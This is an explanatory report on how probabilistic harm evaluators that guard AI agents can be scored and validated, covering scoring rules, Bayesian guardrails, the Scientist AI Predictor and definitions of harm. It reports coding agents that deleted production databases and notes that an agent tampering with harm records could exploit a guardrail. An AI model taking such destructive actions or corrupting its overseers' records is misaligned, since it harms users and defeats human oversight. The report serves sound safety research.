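# Predicting harm before it happens: how probabilistic harm evaluators can be validated before the outcomes are known

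## What a harm evaluator predicts, and what makes it hard to check

A harm evaluator is a system that estimates the probability that a defined harm will follow from a state of the world, or from an action proposed in it, within a stated period. It can be used to oversee AI agents, which are programs that write code, run commands and alter data with little human supervision. The evaluator estimates the probability that an action will cause harm before the action runs, and a rule called a guardrail can then block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

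Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes current safety tests of AI systems as spot checks. Testers try a system on selected cases, and a clean result may mean only that they did not think of the dangerous ones. A harm evaluator instead judges each case as it arises, but somebody then has to find out whether its probabilities are reliable. Many of the tools for doing so come from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score now named after him.

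### The prediction

In symbols, the evaluator is a function E(s, t) that estimates

P(H occurs between t and t + h, given s)

where s is the state at time t, including any action under consideration, H is the harm event and h is the horizon, the period within which the harm must occur to count. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, set the problem up in much this way, with harm as a variable that takes the value 1 or 0 and a context made up of a state and a proposed action. They leave the definition of harm open. Any harm will do, provided that one can express it as a yes-or-no event.

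For example, an AI agent that maintains an online shop's software might ask to run a script on the live customer database that copies the delivery addresses into a new table and then deletes the old one. The evaluator processes the request, the script and the state of the backups, and returns 0.02. With a 30-day horizon, this means that if the script runs now, there is a 2% chance that it will cause the shop to lose or corrupt customer records in that time. The estimate is conditional on the script running now, because otherwise it would also depend on whether anybody blocks the script. With a one-year horizon, the estimate could be higher for the same script.

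Accidents of this kind have happened. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported a similar loss by an engineer using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to update a website.

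Claude Code now has a built-in automated check similar to a harm evaluator. It reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Anthropic graded flagged sessions for severity on a scale from 0 to 10, it rated the deletion of rows from a production database 7. The check either blocks or allows an action, and that decision can be plainly right or wrong in a single case, which is usually not true of the probability a harm evaluator gives.

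### Why one outcome settles so little

A single outcome can refute a predicted probability only if the prediction was exactly 0 or exactly 1. Suppose the shop runs the change and a week later finds 3,000 addresses missing. That does not show that 2% was wrong, because at 2% about one such change in fifty would end this way, and this may have been one of them. Thirty days without harm would not have shown that 2% was right either, since that would also be the more likely outcome if the probability were 20%.

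Part of the difficulty is that "wrong" has two senses. If harm occurs after an estimate of 2%, the estimate looks wrong ex post, but it may have been the best available ex ante, given what was known when the agent made its request. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its design for an AI predictor that would serve as a guardrail. The predictor aims to estimate the probability that the available information supports, which the paper distinguishes from the unknown process that generates events. The paper's safety argument holds only relative to that probability. An estimate can therefore be faultless ex ante and still far from the truth if a hazard has left no trace in the data.

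Many outcomes together, however, can test an evaluator much better than one can. Suppose one evaluator gives each of fifty similar changes a 2% probability of harm, and another gives each 20%. A single harmless change has a probability of 0.98 under the first and 0.80 under the second, which hardly separates them. If the changes are independent, the probability that all fifty prove harmless is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, under the first evaluator and 0.80⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, under the second. Similarly, 1,000 independent changes rated at 2% should produce about 20 harms. Chance alone could easily make that 12 or 28, but 50 harms would discredit the 2% figure.

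Evaluators seldom return the same number a thousand times, so a checker needs some way to pool predictions that differ. Scoring rules do this.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the predicted probability of harm, and let y be 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score for the case is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if harm occurred and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, so it depends only on the probability the evaluator gave to what happened. For both, the overall score is the average over all predictions, and lower is better.

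| Predicted probability of harm | Brier, no harm | Brier, harm | Logarithmic, no harm | Logarithmic, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Scoring conventions vary, which can make published figures confusing to compare. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which traces the logarithmic score back at least to Good in 1952, treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both orientations exist and that most recent work treats lower as better. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for both classes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the figures above for a yes-or-no event.

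Brier's worry was that a grading scheme might tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into forecasting something other than what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes that harm has probability q but states p, the expected score is

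q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic score has the same property.

Some plausible alternatives to the squared score lack this property. Suppose a checker used the plain distance between p and y. If the evaluator believed the chance of harm was 2%, its expected score would be 0.02 + 0.96p, which is lowest at p = 0. The checker would therefore reward the evaluator for reporting zero risk instead of the 2% it believes. Gneiting and Raftery make a similar point about a linear score, which they find improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

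### Calibration, and telling cases apart

An evaluator is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the cases it rates at 5% end in harm. An evaluator can be calibrated even if it can't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. For example, four evaluators might each rate the same 10,000 database changes, 200 of which end in harm.

| Evaluator | Probabilities returned | Brier | Logarithmic |
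|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 2% for every change | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Discriminating | 51% for 200 changes, of which 102 end in harm; 1% for the other 9,800, of which 98 do | 0.0147 | 0.069 |
| Exaggerating | 90% for the same 200 changes; 10% for the same 9,800 | 0.0257 | 0.148 |
| Always zero | 0% for every change | 0.0200 | infinite |

The average-rate evaluator is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a reckless script the same probability as a careful one. A guardrail that relied on it would block every change or none, depending on the threshold. The discriminating evaluator is equally well calibrated, and it does better on both scores because it concentrates just over half of the harms in 2% of the changes. The exaggerating evaluator separates the cases just as well, but it scores worse than the average-rate evaluator because its numbers are far too high. This is fairly easy to fix.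 Once the checker knows that "90%" means 51% and "10%" means 1%, a simple conversion makes its output match the discriminating evaluator's. No conversion can do this for the average-rate evaluator, because its output contains no information about the individual case. If the 2% in the running example came from such a system, the shop has learned nothing about its own script.

Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as maximizing sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, subject to calibration. They note that forecasts of the long-run average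 are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

The choice of score matters when harm is rare. As the last row of the table shows, an evaluator that always returns zero has a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one that always returns the average rate, but its logarithmic score becomes infinitely bad at the first harm. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. If one in a thousand routine changes does harm, an evaluator that always returns 0.1% would have a Brier score of about 0.001 on those changes, far better than the discriminating evaluator above, despite having no skill.

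### What stands in the way

These calculations require a long list of predictions and a reliable record of whether each predicted event happened. Such a record is harder to get for harm than for weather, where forecasters can usually tell by evening whether it rained.

People may dispute the harm label, the recorded verdict on whether harm occurred. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, observe that the things AI evaluations try to measure are often abstract and even contested. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems without ground truth, includes cases in which nobody can directly observe or trace the consequences. The outcome may also come late. Weidinger and colleagues cite drug side effects that appear only once many patients are taking the medicine.

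The evaluator's own decision can hide the outcome. If a guardrail blocks the database change, nobody sees what the change would have done. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that logs kept under a strict approval rule can't show what a looser rule would have led to without further evidence, or at least wide bounds. The worst harms are also rare, so there are few cases to test on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on only 52 real dangerous actions, of which the check missed 17%, or about nine.

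### Retroactive and recursive validation

Retroactive validation scores a recorded prediction against the outcome once it is known. Before the online shop runs the change, it stores the prediction of 0.02 with the date, the definition of harm and the horizon. On day 30 an engineer inspects the customer records and enters 0 if no harm occurred or 1 if it did, which gives a Brier score of 0.0004 or 0.9604 respectively. The shop keeps this score with those of all the other predictions. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with harm rates. They predicted how often an agent would break policy under two new approval rules and fixed the predictions before reading the live results. Both predictions fell within their preregistered margin of 1.5 percentage points.

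Recursive validation scores a prediction against a later or better-informed evaluation, which also needs validation. Suppose that an hour after the change, a second evaluation uses the error log, finds 400 addresses that do not match their customers, and estimates a 30% probability of harm. The original 2% prediction then has a squared error of 0.0784 and seems much too low. On day 7, a third evaluation compares the whole table with a backup, traces the mismatches to a harmless formatting difference, and estimates 1%. Scored against this 1%, the second evaluation has a squared error of 0.0841 and the original prediction has one of 0.0001. On day 30, the engineer's inspection provides an actual outcome for scoring the third evaluation.

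The first feedback came within an hour instead of a month, but each score is only as good as the evaluation it is based on. The second evaluation had more information than the first but was less accurate, and if nobody had checked it too, the shop would have drawn the wrong lesson. If two evaluations both miss the same problem, such as empty backups, they will agree and both be wrong.

Neither "retroactive validation" nor "recursive validation" appears to have an established use in this sense, so the definitions here are provisional. The nearest named idea is Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal for getting long-range forecasts from AI models that optimize only for doing well on what people can soon verify. A model predicts what it will predict at the next step. That next prediction determines an intermediate reward, and the real outcome determines the reward at the last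 step. Recursive validation uses the same kind of chain to judge forecasts that an evaluator has already made, whereas *Recursive forecasting* uses it to elicit good forecasts.

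## How an evaluator arrives at a probability of harm

How an evaluator computes a probability of harm matters, even though a checker can score the online shop's 2% without knowing the method. Each method depends on an assumption that the computation cannot test and only outcomes can confirm. A Bayesian guardrail assumes that one of the theories it considers is true. The Scientist AI Predictor assumes that its data contain some sign of the hazard. A calculation over a tree of possible continuations assumes that someone has labeled the ends of the branches correctly.

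### The Bayesian guardrail

Nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (online in 2024 and at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025), Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a number that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. The guardrail compares that number with its threshold.

The calculation needs a list of theories, some data and the action being considered. Each theory is a probability model that assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm after any given action. Each theory starts with a prior, a weight for how plausible it is before the data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new weight is the theory's posterior.

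Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates is like taking a vote, and the member who is right may be in the minority. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but a single alarmist could then block everything. Bengio and colleagues' solution considers both how much harm a theory predicts and how plausible the theory is given the data.

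Suppose the shop considers three theories about its agent's scripts, and the agent has so far run ten scripts, all harmless.

| Theory | Harm per script | Prior | Probability of ten harmless scripts | Posterior | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 1% | 0.50 | 0.904 | 0.709 | 0.0071 |
| Fallible agent | 5% | 0.30 | 0.599 | 0.282 | 0.0141 |
| Reckless agent | 30% | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.0027 |

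The last column adds up to about 2.4%, which is the ordinary Bayesian estimate of the probability that the next script does harm. The guardrail instead picks the theory with the largest entry in that column and uits probability of harm. Here that "cautious but plausible" theory is the fallible agent, which gives 5%. The reckless theory predicts far more harm, but after ten harmless scripts its weight is too small for it to have the largest entry.

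If the observations are independent, then after enough of them the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The guardrail takes its estimate from the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. As data accumulate, the true theory ends up with more weight than any other, so another theory can match its product only by predicting a higher probability of harm. The guardrail therefore selects either the true theory or one that predicts more harm.

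The theorem guarantees that some number of observations is enough, but it does not give the number. If the agent is reckless, ten scripts were too few to show it, and the guardrail's 5% is a sixth of the true probability. The number needed depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If the reckless theory is true, each further script multiplies its weight relative to the fallible theory by a typical factor of 1.4. If two theories give probabilities of harm of 1% and 0.1%, and 1% is correct, the factor is only about 1.014, so theories about rare harms take far longer to separate.

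### When the data are not independent

An agent's scripts are rarely independent, since what it runs next depends on how the last script went. Without independence, the true theory's weight may not climb toward 1, but Bengio and colleagues use Ville's inequality to show that it is unlikely to fall very far.

They explain that 1 divided by the true theory's weight behaves like a stock price that can never be negative and never rises on average. The chance that such a price ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty, because otherwise one could buy the stock, sell it after the twentyfold rise and make money on average. So, with a probability of at least 95%, the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior, however long the agent runs.

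This lets the guardrail discard theories whose weight has fallen too far and take the highest probability of harm among the rest. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the highest remaining estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

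The shop does not know which theory is true, so it has to use the smallest prior, 0.20. For a 95% guarantee, α must be just under 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The reckless theory's weight is 0.009, so it drops out and the bound is 5%. For a 99% guarantee on the same data, α must be just under 0.002, so the reckless theory stays in and the bound rises to 30%.

Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a set level counted as an explosion and ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain Bayesian average.

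In the simulation, with large α, the guardrail's estimate exceeded the true probability of harm considerably more often than the theorem guarantees. But the estimate was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, so a checker who pooled all actions would have missed the most important failures.

### If the true theory is missing

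Both guarantees require the true theory to have a prior above zero. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it favors heads and that it favors tails to the same degree. The weights never settle, because chance runs of heads and tails bring each theory close to certainty again and again.

Suppose the shop's backup disk failed last week, so any mistake is now permanent. None of the three theories allows for this, but their weights still add up to 1 and the calculation still returns 5%. More data would shift weight toward the theories whose predictions are most accurate overall, but these might still predict too little harm.

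If harm follows many more than 5% of the scripts that the guardrail rated at 5%, something is missing from the list. The test has to be one-sided because 5% is an upper bound, not a forecast. If the agent is in fact careful, 5% is too high by design, so it isn't a fault that its expected Brier score is 0.0016 worse than that of a 1% forecast. The 2.4% average is an ordinary probability, so a checker can score it in the usual way.

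The recorded outcomes must also be accurate. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no observation can distinguish them. If the recording ever fails, the data will tend to favor the theory about records, because the system has access only to the records. An agent that could tamper with the records could exploit this.

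### The Scientist AI Predictor

Three theories fit in a table, but a realistic list of theories about software, backups and the people who look after them would be too long to go through one by one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) instead proposes training a neural network, the Scientist AI Predictor, to approximate the posterior directly. The predictor is still a design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), an overview from LawZero, the organization developing it, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

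The Predictor takes a statement, such as "the shop will lose customer records within 30 days", and a context, both in ordinary language, and returns the probability that the statement is true. The correct answer in training is the posterior P_n, which comes from updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on a fixed set of n records. The training objective reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers, written Q, equal P_n on every question.

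When the system prepares the records, it stores the coding agent's statement "this script is safe" only as something the agent wrote. The script's safety is still unknown, and the Predictor must estimate it from all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements such as "the backups are complete". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these, and the system averages over them to get a better answer. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, because such a reward might teach it to steer events instead of predicting them.

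The guardrail then compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains. It does so in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

excess = log-odds of harm if it acts − log-odds of harm if it abstains

The guardrail blocks an action if its excess probability of harm over the alternative reaches a threshold. A negative excess counts as zero. Bengio and colleagues define this rule for releasing a prediction, with "no prediction" as the alternative. For an agent's action, the alternative would be a cautious default, such as not running a script.

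Suppose the shop has a 0.5% chance of losing records if the script does not run, and a 2% chance if it does. Running the script raises the log-odds from −5.29 to −3.89, an excess of 1.40. A threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, would block the script. If the database is already failing, and the chance is 10% without the script and 11% with it, the excess is only 0.11. The script may then run, although the probability of harm is more than five times as high as in the first case.

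So the guardrail measures how much an action raises the probability of harm, not the overall probability. This seems a sensible basis for blocking, provided that doing nothing is reasonably safe. But it makes validation harder, because the excess depends on the probability of harm if the shop runs the script and the probability if it doesn't, and the shop can observe only one of the two outcomes.

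### What the safety bound covers

Training will not produce P_n exactly, and some imperfect Predictors could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with always abstaining. The limit applies to the whole deployment and not to a single answer. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

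P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by sorting Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in a band disagree with P_n by about the same total amount. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is an upper bound on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any band were dangerous before training, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

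The dispute is over whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because the harms they consider would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to pass 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users. If each error were made by 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful in this example, since a Predictor that fails to recognize one kind of manipulation may fail to recognize it with every user.

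C_bad is expected to be small because training contains no signal that favors dangerous Predictors. In practice, neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

The argument also leaves out harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause. The shop's lost addresses are an example, because one estimate that is too low is enough to let the script through. For everyday accidents like this, the shop would have to rely on the Predictor's accuracy rather than the safety bound.

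The bound also holds only relative to P_n, not the true distribution, which Bengio and colleagues write as P*. If the backup disk has failed and nothing in the data indicates this, the chance of lost records might be 2% under P_n and 40% under P*. A Predictor that answers 2% then has no training loss on this question, and its answer counts as correct under the theorem. Only more data could bring P_n closer to P*, because more computing power would just bring Q closer to P_n. Whether the data reveal the relevant hazards is, Bengio and colleagues write, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

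Even a perfect match with P_n would not make the whole deployment safe, because many small risks can add up. With a threshold of 0.69, ten scripts could each raise the log-odds by 0.5 and all pass. If the increases were additive, together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the guardrail's ability to keep the total within the limit as a separate assumption that somebody must check for each deployment.

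Confirming that the Predictor is calibrated, including in situations with little data, would require observed outcomes. If harm is much more frequent than predicted, the outcomes alone will not show why. The network may have failed to learn P_n, which calls for more training, or P_n may be far from the truth, which calls for more data.

### Adding up the harmful branches

An evaluator can sometimes calculate the probabilities of what comes next instead of estimating them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, October 2026) used these probabilities to calculate how likely a model is to produce a harmful answer to a given prompt.

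The method builds a tree in which the root is the prompt, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a text of a fixed maximum length. The full tree would be far too large, so the method keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and assigns the discarded probability to a state labeled "unknown". A judge, which may be another language model, labels each leaf 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The method then works backward from the leaves, calculating the value of each branching point as the probability-weighted average of the values one step further on and counting discarded branches as 0. The value at the root is the probability of reaching a harmful leaf within the tree.

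For a two-step example, let the coding agent write a script of two lines and treat each line as one step.

| First line | Second line | Probability of the path | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the table (0.70) | Checks the copy (0.95) | 0.665 | Harmless |
| Copies the table (0.70) | Deletes the original unchecked (0.05) | 0.035 | Harmful |
| Deletes the table (0.20) | Restores it from yesterday's backup (0.40) | 0.080 | Harmless |
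| Deletes the table (0.20) | Carries on without it (0.60) | 0.120 | Harmful |
| Anything else (0.10) | Not explored | 0.100 | Unknown |

The probability of a harmful ending is 0.05 if the script starts by copying the table and 0.60 if it starts by deleting it. These two starts have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, so together they contribute 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.155, or 15.5%, to the probability of harm. The remaining 10% is unexplored and could be anywhere from entirely harmless to entirely harmful, so the full probability lies between 15.5% and 25.5%, provided that the labels are right.

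The most likely script is harmless, so a tester who looked only at that script would find nothing wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found this in four small open models. All four refused a set of harmful requests when they gave their single most likely answer, but the probability of reaching a harmful continuation ranged from 0.002 to 0.211 across the models.

The discarded branches can matter. If the tree keeps 99% of the probability at each of eight steps, it covers at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the total probability of the possible continuations. But in their experiments, Kapoor and colleagues also kept at most two tokens per step, so the 92% guarantee no longer holds wherever those two tokens have a combined probability below 99%.

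### Errors in the labels

The calculation is exact, but any error in the labels carries over to the result. Yesterday's backup does not contain the addresses that customers entered today. If losing them counts as harm, the third path in the table should be labeled "harmful", and the probability rises from 15.5% to 23.5%. If the judge instead overlooks the harm in the fourth path, the probability falls to 3.5%. Nothing in the tree shows which probability is right, so the judge's labels, both harmful and harmless, would have to be checked against outcomes.

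Kapoor and colleagues note that all their probabilities are conditional on the judge they used. They also checked the results with a different judge, a classifier that labeled 100 new answers to each of 540 prompts per model as harmful or not. The rank correlation between the calculated probability and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model, so the method distinguishes riskier prompts from safer ones fairly well. However, this comparison measures only how well two AI judges agree about text, and it includes no data on actual harm.

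For an agent that acts in the world, the probabilities of the branches are uncertain too, because no model supplies the chance that a server fails or a customer complains. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from records of earlier runs. Experts define a small number of states, such as "stove on, agent in the kitchen", and mark some as unsafe. The system then counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other state. In the paper's household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded moves, or 16.85%. The system uses these counts to calculate the probability that the agent will stay out of the unsafe states, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

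Here outcomes have to confirm the labels, but also that the counts still apply to new tasks and that the current state contains everything relevant to the next move. A stove that has been on for an hour is more dangerous than one that has been on for a minute, but the system can take this into account only if the experts included how long the stove has been on in the state.

In tests with household agents, Wang and colleagues found that prompting the agent again when risk was high cut unsafe behavior by 65%, while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. This does not show that the probabilities were accurate, because an agent may become more careful after any warning, accurate or not. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, deliberately corrupted the predictions that a guardrail gave to an agent and found that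 the improvement in safety could persist.

A direct test of prediction compared seven models' forecasts with what happened next in recorded runs. The forecasts were much less reliable further ahead. Some models missed many of the risky actions but still had fairly high accuracy, because most of the recorded actions were harmless and the models got those right.

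## Deciding whether harm occurred

On day 30 the engineer at the online shop compares the customer records with an old copy and finds 40 wrong addresses. The engineer still can't tell whether to enter 0 or 1, because customers may have mistyped some of the addresses and a failing disk might have corrupted others whether or not the script ran. The shop also has to decide whether 40 wrong addresses among 50,000 customers count as harm. Waiting gives the engineer more facts about the database, but the harm label also depends on how the shop defines harm, and often on what would have happened without the script.

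### Bad states and losses

One approach defines harm by a list of bad states. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman's list, discussed in the appendices to *Counterfactual harm*, includes pain, disease, disability and death. For the shop, the bad state could be a wrong address in the table, which is easy to check. But some harms leave nobody in a bad state. For example, a thief who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

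The main alternative is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. It needs a utility function U for how well off the person is, a causal model of the situation, and a default action ā to compare with. If action a in context x led to outcome y, the harm is

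h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced. Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off under y*, multiplied by the probability of y* given what did happen. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so they can't cancel the harm.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural resistance, half of those whom treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms none, but counting deaths would not reveal this difference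 because both treatments have a 20% death rate.

Whether an action did harm depends on the default action it is compared with. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the treatment did no harm compared with no treatment. If a doctor gives no treatment where the guidelines require treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, and the expected harm of not treating is above zero. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found that harm comparisons can be circular when there are more than two options. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer to compare expected utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking. Expected utilities are also easier to check, because a trial can estimate average outcomes without establishing what would have happened to each patient. But comparing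 them no longer distinguishes between the two treatments above.

### The causal account

Suppose the script deletes the address table at noon and the disk fails at one o'clock, which would have destroyed the table anyway. By day 30 the shop is no worse off than it would have been without the script, so the formula gives zero harm. Most people would still say the script did harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that gives this answer. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

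- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default level depends on the context. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a country where he can't. To test whether an action caused a loss, one may change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. In the shop's case, the disk failure did not destroy the table, because the table was already gone. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the script, the table survives, so the script caused the loss.

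Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by extending their formula to count only the direct effect of an action. But the two accounts give different answers in another example from the appendices to *Counterfactual harm*. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier only if the officer tries, and another will shoot him only if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier dead.

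The officer did no harm under the counterfactual account, because the soldier would have died either way. He did harm the soldier under the causal account, which allows one to hold fixed the fact that the sniper waiting for a rescue attempt never fired. With that fact held fixed, if the officer had attempted a rescue, neither sniper would have fired and the soldier would have lived. Richens and colleagues consider this finding of harm a false positive, since events could never have gone that way.

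Beckers and colleagues offer their own counterexample. A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the guideline treatment is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the right comparison is with no treatment. This is reasonable, but someone then has to choose the comparison case by case. The default utility in the causal account needs a similar choice. If the shop makes that choice after seeing the outcome, it can turn a 1 into a 0, so it should store the choice with the prediction.

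### How many were harmed

Even with an agreed definition, the counterfactual label can't be observed after the event. Suppose the shop runs the script on a random half of its customer accounts. After 30 days, 10% of those accounts have a wrong address, compared with 6% of the rest. The accounts fall into four groups, depending on whether the address would be wrong with the script and whether it would be wrong without it, but nobody can tell which group a given account belongs to.

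| Address without the script | Address with the script | Effect of the script | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Harmed | a |
| Wrong | Right | Helped | b |
| Wrong | Wrong | None | c |
| Right | Right | None | The rest |

The experiment gives two equations:

a + c = 10%

b + c = 6%

Since b cannot be negative, c is between 0 and 6%, so a = 10% − c is between 4% and 10%. At the extremes, the script either harms 4% of accounts and helps none, or harms 10% and helps 6%. Both cases would produce the same data, so testing more accounts would not show which is true.

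In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that limits of this kind are the tightest the data allow. They can still be very wide. If the click rate is 50% for both the old and new versions of a page, the change may have put off anywhere from none to half of all users.

The label for an individual account is uncertain for the same reason. If the engineer picks a random account that has a wrong address after the script ran, the probability that the script harmed it is *a* / 10%, which could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

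Background information can narrow the limits. Suppose half of the accounts are old and half are new. Among old accounts, 18% have wrong addresses with the script and 2% without it. Among new accounts, the rates are 2% and 10%. The overall rates are still 10% and 6%, but the share harmed is now between 16% and 18% among old accounts and between 0% and 2% among new ones, so the overall share harmed is between 8% and 10%.

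Kallus shows that the data give an exact share only if, within each such group, the outcome under one of the two options is certain. If addresses never went wrong without the script, c would be zero and the share harmed would be exactly 10%. Software often comes close to meeting this condition. Database rows rarely disappear on their own, so an engineer can usually treat a backup as a record of what would have happened, but no such record exists for a person's health or career.

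The shop can therefore use the Brier score to evaluate a predicted probability that an address will be wrong if the script runs, because it observes that outcome. It cannot score a predicted probability that the script will make the customer worse off, and can only reject such predictions if their average falls outside the limits. An average of 2% would fail, while 5% and 9% would both pass.

### Can harm be specified at all?

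Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no definition of harm can ever be complete. Young raises two objections, "recursive validation" and "retroactive validation", to an evaluator E(s, t) much like the one in this report. Verifying the evaluator requires the ground truth about harm, which nobody has defined, and observing harm afterward requires the same missing definition. When a prediction fails, its defenders can say that the harm was unforeseeable or redefine harm so that the case no longer counts.

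Young's central theorem uses information theory. Let O be the true verdict on whether a state is harmful, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy of O measures how uncertain the verdict is before one knows anything about the case. The mutual information between O and I measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that

mutual information(O; I) < entropy(O)

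so some uncertainty always remains. The proof is a sketch in two steps. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that I lacks. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts this.

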